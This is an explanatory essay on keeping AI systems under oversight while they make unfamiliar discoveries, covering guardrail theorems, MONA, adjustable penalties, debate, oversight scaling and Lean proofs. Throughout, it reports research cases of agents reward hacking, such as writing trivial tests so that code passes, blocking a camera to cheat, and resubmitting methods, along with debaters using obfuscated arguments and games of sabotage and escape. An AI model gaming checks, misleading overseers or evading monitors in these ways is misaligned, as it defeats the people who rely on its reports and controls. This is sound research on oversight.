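The method also depends heavily on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and it is useful only if R × C is small.

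The argument for a small R is that a serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors that share a cause could be far more likely to occur together. Bengio and colleagues say that tests could disprove a claim that R is small but can't by themselves confirm it.

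Small risks can also add up. With α = 0.1, the guardrail could release 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects accumulate, the odds of harm become about 8,100 times as high. The safety argument therefore holds only if the combined risk from all releases stays below an acceptable level. The rule also treats withholding an answer as safe, which may be wrong when a patient needs one urgently.

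The theorem's most important limitation for unfamiliar answers is that it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. A predictor can reason perfectly and still miss a danger that nothing in its data reveals. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s, the chemicals seemed unusually safe, and chemists didn't work out the threat to the ozone layer until 1974. A novelty filter would have blocked both chlorofluorocarbons and penicillin.

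## What is lost when an AI may only follow plans its overseer approves?

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Developers reward the agent for one step at a time, and the reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful that step will be later. The agent therefore has a reason to learn a long plan only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

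### Foresight from approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each state s, the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A(s, a):

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer can spend as long as they like on the approval and can ask the agent to explain its action first. They must not base the approval on what the action led to.

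MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that only works over two or more steps. It keeps later rewards from affecting the training of earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain from a single action that misleads the overseer. A step that looks good by itself could also happen to set up an exploit, so MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that none occurs.

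### The test-writing experiment

In the main coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each basic Python problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code score.

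This arrangement rewards easy tests. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are both correct, so each earns 0.1. If the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total rewards are 0.7 and 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with the code score, which teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains that step only on the 0.1, which is the same for both sets.

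The researchers trained ten models with each method, using the same scores. After about 500 training steps, the models under ordinary reinforcement learning were exploiting the tests. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The corresponding MONA model called Python's sorting function. The MONA models did better on high-quality tests that weren't used in training, but they earned less of the measured reward, so developers who compared the models by that reward would have chosen the worse ones.

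The researchers had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They think this prompt affected what the model explored. The experiment is still good evidence that MONA can remove an exploit that the overseer isn't checking for. But it can't show how many discoveries MONA would prevent, because the problems were simple exercises with known solutions.

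### Good plans that nobody understands

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand, just as it won't learn harmful ones. They write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because humans found the foresight behind it surprising.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from every starting point. It picks the action that leaves the expert best placed, which may be one the expert would never have thought of. If the overseer recognises the value of an action that people take one time in a trillion, a MONA agent can choose it every time, whereas a quantilizer seldom would.

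The value of Move 37 would have been hard to recognise because it depended on how AlphaGo played afterwards. A human who took over after the move might have wasted it, and then even an overseer who perfectly forecast the human's results would have given the move low approval. The overseer could instead forecast how well AlphaGo would do if it carried on, but this requires predicting play that the overseer doesn't understand.

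If an overseer underestimates a move even slightly, the agent can end up never playing it. Suppose the overseer gives a conventional move an approval of 0.55 and a brilliant one 0.50. A fully trained agent will always play the conventional move, however much better the brilliant one is. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general result for agents that maximise their total reward from individual steps, which is that training preserves the best final outcomes only if the actions that maximise the step rewards also maximise the outcome.

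But many discoveries don't require anyone to foresee the answer. An overseer can approve of screening 10,000 compounds without knowing which will work. Approval of the screen can't depend on whether it succeeds, but the agent and the overseer both see the results before the next step. MONA therefore allows surprising results from sensible experiments, but it excludes plans whose early steps make sense to the overseer only after the plan has succeeded.

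How much the approval requirement excludes depends on how the overseer sets the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to set it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column below shows how each would treat a surprising but good plan.

| What the approval depends on | When the surprising plan could get through |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of finishing the task themselves | If the overseer can see how to finish it |
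| The overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be if the agent continues | If the overseer can see why it would help |
| A forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | If the predictor can see why it would help |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulator | If the overseer follows it up well |
| The result when the AI finishes the task in a simulator | If the simulator is accurate |
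| The real result | If the result can be measured correctly |

The lower rows rely more on outcomes, so they allow more good plans. They also allow more exploits, because an exploit produces an outcome that scores well. The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning and has none of MONA's safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it and carrying it out.

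An overseer can also learn. Many strong poker players once dismissed the overbet, so as overseers they would probably have rated it poorly. A player who has since studied why it works could approve it. MONA would then allow the strategy, but only after someone else had discovered it.

### Does the advice against using MONA still hold?

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They considered those agents too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They advised better monitoring first, because developers could probably still detect and correct exploits before these did catastrophic harm. The exception was for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Farquhar and colleagues also expected the general advice to stop applying as capabilities grew, especially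 once models seemed able to copy themselves.

Developers still train agents on outcomes. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used only outcome rewards to train an open 14-billion-parameter model that topped the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. Researchers have therefore made step-by-step supervision a central problem. Step rewards alone don't prevent multi-step hacking, though using them may resemble a move towards MONA. The test-writing experiment used step rewards with both methods, and the exploit appeared whenever training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

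*TAP* (2026) adds evidence that training on average reward can make agents less careful. In its tasks, acting on a request immediately is usually harmless and faster than checking first, but it causes harm in a risky version of the task that makes up around 10% of episodes. Acting immediately earned more reward on average, even though it caused every harmful episode. Before training, the agents avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of risky episodes on one benchmark, and training on average reward made them check even less often.

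These results weaken the argument that the stakes are low, but they don't strongly support MONA. The harm in these tasks is measurable and can come from a single careless action, so developers could address it by changing the reward. MONA is meant for multi-step exploits that developers can't see. When the final answer can be tested exactly, giving up training on outcomes would still sacrifice a lot for little benefit. The exception for disguised failures matters more now because agents that work on longer tasks have more opportunities to prepare an exploit.

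Some critics doubt that developers would ever accept worse performance from MONA to fix a problem they can't see. Defenders reply that developers may notice the effects without knowing the cause. For example, a coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Its developers might blame the resulting failures on bad luck until they find that code from a MONA agent fails less often. Defenders also argue for practising early, since a first attempt at writing approvals is likely to go badly. Both arguments support testing MONA on realistic tasks now, but not necessarily training every system with it.

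### Learned approval

Human overseers can't assess every step of a large training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict what the overseers would approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in a small grid game used earlier by Farquhar and colleagues. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then collecting a reward for each box it pushes in.

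In the original results, an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and approval calculated from an ideal strategy, the agent never cheated and played as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple learned models, one predicting the probability of intended play and the other the probability of cheating. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games.

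Learned approval may not be the only cause of this agent's poor performance. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could produce either competent play or cheating.

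The approval models can also hurt performance more than their designers expect, because the agent has no later rewards to correct the models' errors. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the ideal approval in the same game. With larger errors, the agent needed to optimise over several steps of real reward to perform well, but longer horizons also made cheating more common. The agent could safely use a longer horizon if cheating took more steps to set up, but developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps an unknown exploit needs.

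Heath writes that if an overseer of automated science approves experiments because they produce statistically significant results, the agent can learn to collect data selectively until something looks significant. If the overseer judges only the procedure, such as whether the agent preregistered its plan and followed it, the approval "may be too restrictive to discover anything". Heath didn't test this and raises it as a question for future work.

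The second half of the dilemma seems too strong, because a registered experiment can still have a surprising result. The difficulty is choosing which experiments to run. An overseer who checks only the procedure would approve a dull experiment as readily as a brilliant one, so training wouldn't teach the agent to prefer the brilliant one. An overseer who also estimates how much we could learn from each experiment would give some guidance, but would tend to undervalue ideas whose importance they can't see.

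### An adjustable penalty

A fixed rule about what to approve may be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the rule change with experience. Their system has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and may choose another action only if the expected gain outweighs a penalty for departing from the default.

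Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every available action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's scores. If U is the main agent's own estimate of an action's usefulness, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. At zero, the system ignores the overseers, and if λ is large enough, it always chooses the default. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and replaces λ with

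λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the average loss that people are willing to accept and η controls the size of the adjustment.

For example, suppose the default has a usefulness of 4 and a new action has a usefulness of 8. Two overseers each give the default a score of 5, and give the new action 8 and 1. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. With λ = 0.50, the new action is worth 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, so the system chooses it. If the action causes a loss of 1, and α and η are both 0.1, the new λ is

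0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.59.

The new action is now worth only 3.87, so the system chooses the default. Each harmless step lowers λ by 0.01. After two such steps, λ is 0.57, the new action is worth 4.01, and the system chooses it again. If nothing else changes, the system will end up taking this harmful action once every ten steps, which is the highest rate the target allows.

The penalty also counts improvements as departures. If the two overseers had given the new action scores of 8 and 9, both much better than the default, the penalty would still have been 7. This feature comes from Attainable Utility Preservation, an older technique that penalises any large change in an agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. An outstanding answer can therefore receive the same penalty as a dangerous one, and must have a high enough U to overcome it.

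Overman and Bayati prove that over the first n steps, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ* is a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ* = 1 and η = 0.1, the second term is 11/n. It adds 11 percentage points to the limit after 100 steps, but only about a tenth of a point after 10,000. The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss. It makes no assumption about which situations arise, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them.

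### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two interactive stories from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can gain points by behaving unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how useful each action was, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Sonnet also counted ethical violations using the benchmark's categories. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so always choosing the default had a rate of 0%. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

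| Target for violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% did not reduce the reward. The reward was 1.5 higher than with no limit, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. The reward lost to caution therefore depends on how often the most rewarding actions break the rules.

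Adjusting λ can also avoid needless caution. In a separate grid game, an agent had to cross land where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed penalty with an adjustable one at nearly the same overall rate of harm, 22.5% and 22.9% of steps. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with the fixed one. In one winter comparison of 70 steps, the agent with the adjustable penalty visited 36 squares and harmed 55 animals, while the other visited 19 squares and harmed 19 animals. Such adjustment could help with discovery in fields where results arrive quickly, because a run of safe results gives the system more freedom to try unusual actions.

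### When nobody observes the loss

The update requires the loss after each action, but people don't know the loss when they can't check an answer, so they would have to decide what to record. If they record zero, each unchecked answer lowers λ by ηα. With the settings in the worked example, λ falls from 0.50 to zero after 50 answers, and the system then ignores its overseers even if every answer was wrong. If people record a loss of 1, λ rises until the system always chooses the default. They could leave λ unchanged, but it would then reflect only the system's performance on answers people could check.

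A judge could estimate the loss. Overman and Bayati show that random errors that average out to zero matter less over time, but a consistent bias can have a permanent effect. For example, if a judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of the harmful answers, a recorded harm rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%. Answers that are wrong in ways people can't recognise are likely to cause this kind of bias.

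Waiting to check answers works only if the checks come soon enough. If people learn every loss within D steps, the limit on the average loss after n steps rises by D/n. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a day and each takes a year to check, so that D is 365,000. The delay adds 50 percentage points to the limit after two years and 10 after ten years. If some answers can never be checked, there is no D and the guarantee doesn't apply.

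The method also suits frequent, minor harms better than rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With a target of one catastrophe in a million steps and the earlier values of λ₀, λ* and η, the limit allows up to 11 catastrophes near the start. People could begin with λ high enough to rule out every departure from the default, but each safe step would then lower λ by only a ten-millionth, so lowering it by 0.1 would take a million steps. λ would still adjust only after the first catastrophe had happened. Overman and Bayati therefore also recommend monitoring individual actions for such risks.

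Missed discoveries never count as losses when λ is calculated. The default has a loss of zero by assumption, so a system that withholds a correct new proof and does nothing is scored as having taken a perfect step. The only thing that counts in the proof's favor is the agent's own estimate of its usefulness, which people may be no better able to check than the proof itself.

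## Can debate and other oversight methods widen what humans can check?

Filters and penalties limit an AI system to what its overseers can already judge, whereas scalable oversight is meant to increase how much they can judge. If scalable oversight works, overseers can approve correct answers they would otherwise have had to reject, without lowering their standards.

### Four kinds of help

In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the overseer decides whether to accept it. Experimenters often choose which answer the AI must defend, and make it the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses the answer itself. In both versions, the overseer has to notice any flaws without help.

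Debate adds a second AI that challenges the first one's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a computer program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second then says that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number, not understand the whole program. But the judge must get this point right, and the debate must have led to a point that matters.

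In decomposition, an AI splits a hard question into easier ones, and people answer these or check the AI's answers. The overseer must judge whether each answer is right and whether the answers together resolve the original question. Recursive debate combines decomposition with debate by splitting a claim into parts, picking one part to dispute, and splitting that part again.

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker overseer's judgments and hope it learns the skill without copying the overseer's mistakes. The overseer doesn't have to judge the hardest answers, but developers still need a reason to believe the training worked on those answers. Researchers often measure success as the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak overseer scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% if trained on true answers, and it scores 75% when trained on the overseer's judgments.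 It has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. Researchers can't calculate this measure for questions whose true answers are unknown.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate fails if the honest side can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. The AI splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. If the opponent challenges a range without factors, the AI's claim about that range is true and the AI wins the debate.

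Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. If each round splits the disputed claim into ten parts and only one is false, an opponent who guesses which part to challenge has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false part six rounds in a row. A judge who trusts unrefuted arguments will therefore accept some false claims, but distrusting every long argument would mean rejecting many true ones.

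In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, without having to find any flaw in the claim. The prover picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a human judges the final step. The prover gains if it was right about the direction and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to how far off the probability was.

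Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't gain from an error it can't locate, and the estimator's probabilities already imply that the whole claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve this on average against any dishonest prover, with not much more computing power than the prover has. Each split must have few parts, though, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

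The estimator can also defeat some true arguments by giving many of their parts low probabilities. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of error, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Then ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support the drug, so a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the claim. In an argument with twelve steps that must all hold, ρ is 12, and a 5% doubt about each step can become a 60% doubt about the conclusion.

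The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in an argument d levels deep. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and about 1/20,700 when ρ is 12. The smaller the payoff, the more computing the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover from matching it.

When every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim because it can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The prover must also be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly. An AI that reaches a right answer through trained intuition, as AlphaGo partly did with Move 37, may have no such argument to offer. Nobody has yet tested the theorem on a real research problem. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main proof that came from an earlier definition of stability.

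### Experiments with AI judges

Most experiments on debate report only accuracy, which combines false acceptances and false rejections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) counted them separately. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the full problem and judged whether the answer was right. The experiment used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of models.

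With three of the pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy, on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. The judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Tightening a range check or a novelty filter, by contrast, usually adds false rejections. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject right answers when it saw no arguments, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

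Debate made no difference with the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic present, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these two explanations from each other or from the models' general ability.

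The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of their critic's own score, so debate widened what they could check only to about the critic's level. Across all five pairs, the stronger models were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked answers. Their error rates were far above the one false pass in 270 that the unlikely answer in the earlier example required. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, so a single independent critique was nearly as good as a full debate and took less computation.

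Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AIs try to settle their disagreement, or narrow it to one disputed point, instead of defending fixed positions. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, versus 49.2% after ordinary debate. The analysis covers cases where the two AIs start with different answers and one of them is right, and assumes both are honest. When the AIs agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer, so the method relies on them to find the truth and gives little protection if both settle on the same mistake.

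### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

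Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started lower and had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

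People were right more often when they were confident. Of the judgments made alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. Of the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. Accepting only these confident judgments would leave most answers undecided, and their 75% accuracy would still be below the 91% required in the earlier example.

In a choice between two statements, every mistake is both a false acceptance of one and a false rejection of the other, so these figures can't separate the two. A related experiment with AI judges comes closer. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, then measured how often it picked the true statement:

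| Method | True belief: before | After | False belief: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91% | 93% | 13% | 8% |
| Consultancy | 92% | 75% | 11% | 21% |

The false-belief columns matter more for discoveries, because a surprising truth contradicts what the overseer believes. In those columns, the judge still rejected the true statement 92% of the time after debate. Consultancy persuaded it more often, but also led it to abandon true beliefs. Other judges did better, though when Gemini 2.5 Pro held the false belief, debate raised its acceptance of true statements from 4% to only 20%. A model that has been told what to believe may be harder to persuade than a person who is simply mistaken, so these numbers may exaggerate the problem for human overseers.

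People can also be too ready to accept an AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers, which they knew were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73%, the other group 74% and GPT-4 alone 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

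Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

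A person and an AI can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person never checks the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 55%. If an AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, and the person defers to it whenever they don't know, together they score 85%. But the person has accepted every wrong answer the AI gave to a question they couldn't answer alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an influential result from 2022, in which people chatting with an AI did better than either did alone. On factual questions in that study, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the AI than people who ended up wrong, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since harder questions may lead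 to longer conversations.

### As the gap grows

An overseer who can check today's AI may be unable to check a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast oversight weakens by having language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or stop the other. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They then calculated how often an overseer would win against a model with a general rating 400 points higher if oversight were done in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer for the next stage.

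| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, and at this gap debate does barely better than that. Random play almost never wins the other games. Working in stages also has a drawback, because every stage must succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

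On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. If this pattern continued, improving the judge would help more than improving the debaters would hurt. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions and mostly absent on a fourth. The estimates come from models available in early 2025, and extending their trends to far stronger systems is speculative.

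### The argument about fuzzy research tasks

Some work has no clear standard of success even after it is broken into parts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could make AI-run safety research misleading even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

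Under one plan, AI agents would study whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. The agents can't test this directly, since letting a dangerous system act freely could be catastrophic. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict real behaviour. Somebody must also combine many studies into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million times. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all miss the danger if it is, the chance is at least 5%. An estimate that treats the errors as independent can therefore be wildly overconfident even when each study is sound by itself.

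Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents trained on the same data are likely to miss the same errors, and some of their own errors may be unlike any a human would make. Most sciences eventually correct such errors through further experiments, but in this plan the correction could come only after people had deployed an unsafe system.

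Decomposition helps less here than with the software library. Someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and existing methods don't combine uncertain answers well when their errors are related. Weak-to-strong training has a similar problem. Developers could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it learns to design better ones, but they can't check whether the training has worked unless they can tell a good new test from a bad one.

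The best opposing case, Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), predates this argument. Leike writes from experience at the AI company Anthropic that researchers have already made much of this work measurable. Automated audits, for example, score how often a model misbehaves. Leike adds that people only need an AI that is as good as they are at safety research and at least as trustworthy, so they don't have to oversee a superintelligence directly. They can still read and understand what such an AI does. If it lacks good research judgment, it could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

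Later evidence supports the point about measurable work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce each of ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favoured the AI, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

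However, people had chosen the faults and the tests. The agents didn't do the fuzzy part, which is deciding whether a good score on those tests makes a model safe. Chen and colleagues distinguish their tasks from the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. A commenter on Leike's post points out that replication wouldn't remove an error that all the copies share. Being able to read the work gives some protection, though it isn't the same as being able to check it, and experts reading in their own field should do better than Recchia's participants did with surgery and Lojban.

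The argument shows that hidden errors are plausible, but not how common they are. It is strongest where people might not be able to recover from a first mistake. It is weaker for something like a theory about a new molecule, which experiments usually test before an error can do much harm.

### From known answers to unknown ones

The experimenters had to know the right answers to score the judges, which makes the tests easier than real use in several ways. A judge choosing between a true and a false statement always has a right answer available, but on an open question both debaters may be wrong. The judges may also know something already. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85% of the time when Carro and colleagues hadn't told it what to believe. And people who defer to an AI can rely on its past record, which may not extend to problems nobody has solved.

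The evidence carries over best to finding errors. If a critic produces an input that makes a program fail, anyone can run the program and confirm the failure, even if nobody knows how to write a correct one. An answer that survives criticism is harder to interpret, because survival means little unless people know how often the critic finds real flaws. Suppose an unfamiliar answer has a 5% chance of being right, and a critic finds a checkable flaw in 80% of wrong answers and in no right ones. Surviving the critic multiplies the odds by five and raises the chance to 21%. That could easily justify testing the answer in an experiment, but not relying on it. The 80% figure would come from problems with known solutions, and the critic might do much worse on new ones.

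Bowkis and colleagues suggest two closer substitutes. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, roughly as the experiments on law and surgery did. They could also use research problems that people solved only after an AI's training data ended, so the AI can't have seen the solution. Such problems would give a more realistic rate of false acceptances, although people did eventually solve all of them.

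## What happened in mathematics, where a machine can check the answer?

In mathematics, people can accept the answer to an unsolved problem without anyone following the argument, if the AI system supplies a formal proof and a program checks every step. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, and people came to accept the results in different ways. A short calculation confirmed one answer, nine mathematicians read the argument for another, and nobody has read the full argument for a third.

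### How a proof checker works

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number m is even if m = 2a for some whole number a. Lean displays a goal, which is what remains to be proved. Here the goal is to find a whole number c with m + n = 2c, given that m = 2a and n = 2b. The user supplies c = a + b, which changes the goal to 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and then proves this by citing the distributive law from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Lean then assembles a complete record of the steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic.

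Authors normally write short commands and let other parts of Lean fill in the details. Those parts may have bugs, and the author may be an AI system trying to cheat, but neither matters if the kernel rechecks the finished proof, which is why the proof can serve as a certificate.

A Lean file can still look complete when it isn't. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates the placeholder "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it. Lean records "sorry" as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the proof's axioms will find it.

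Until recently, formal proofs of hard theorems took too much labour to be common. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

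### What people still have to trust

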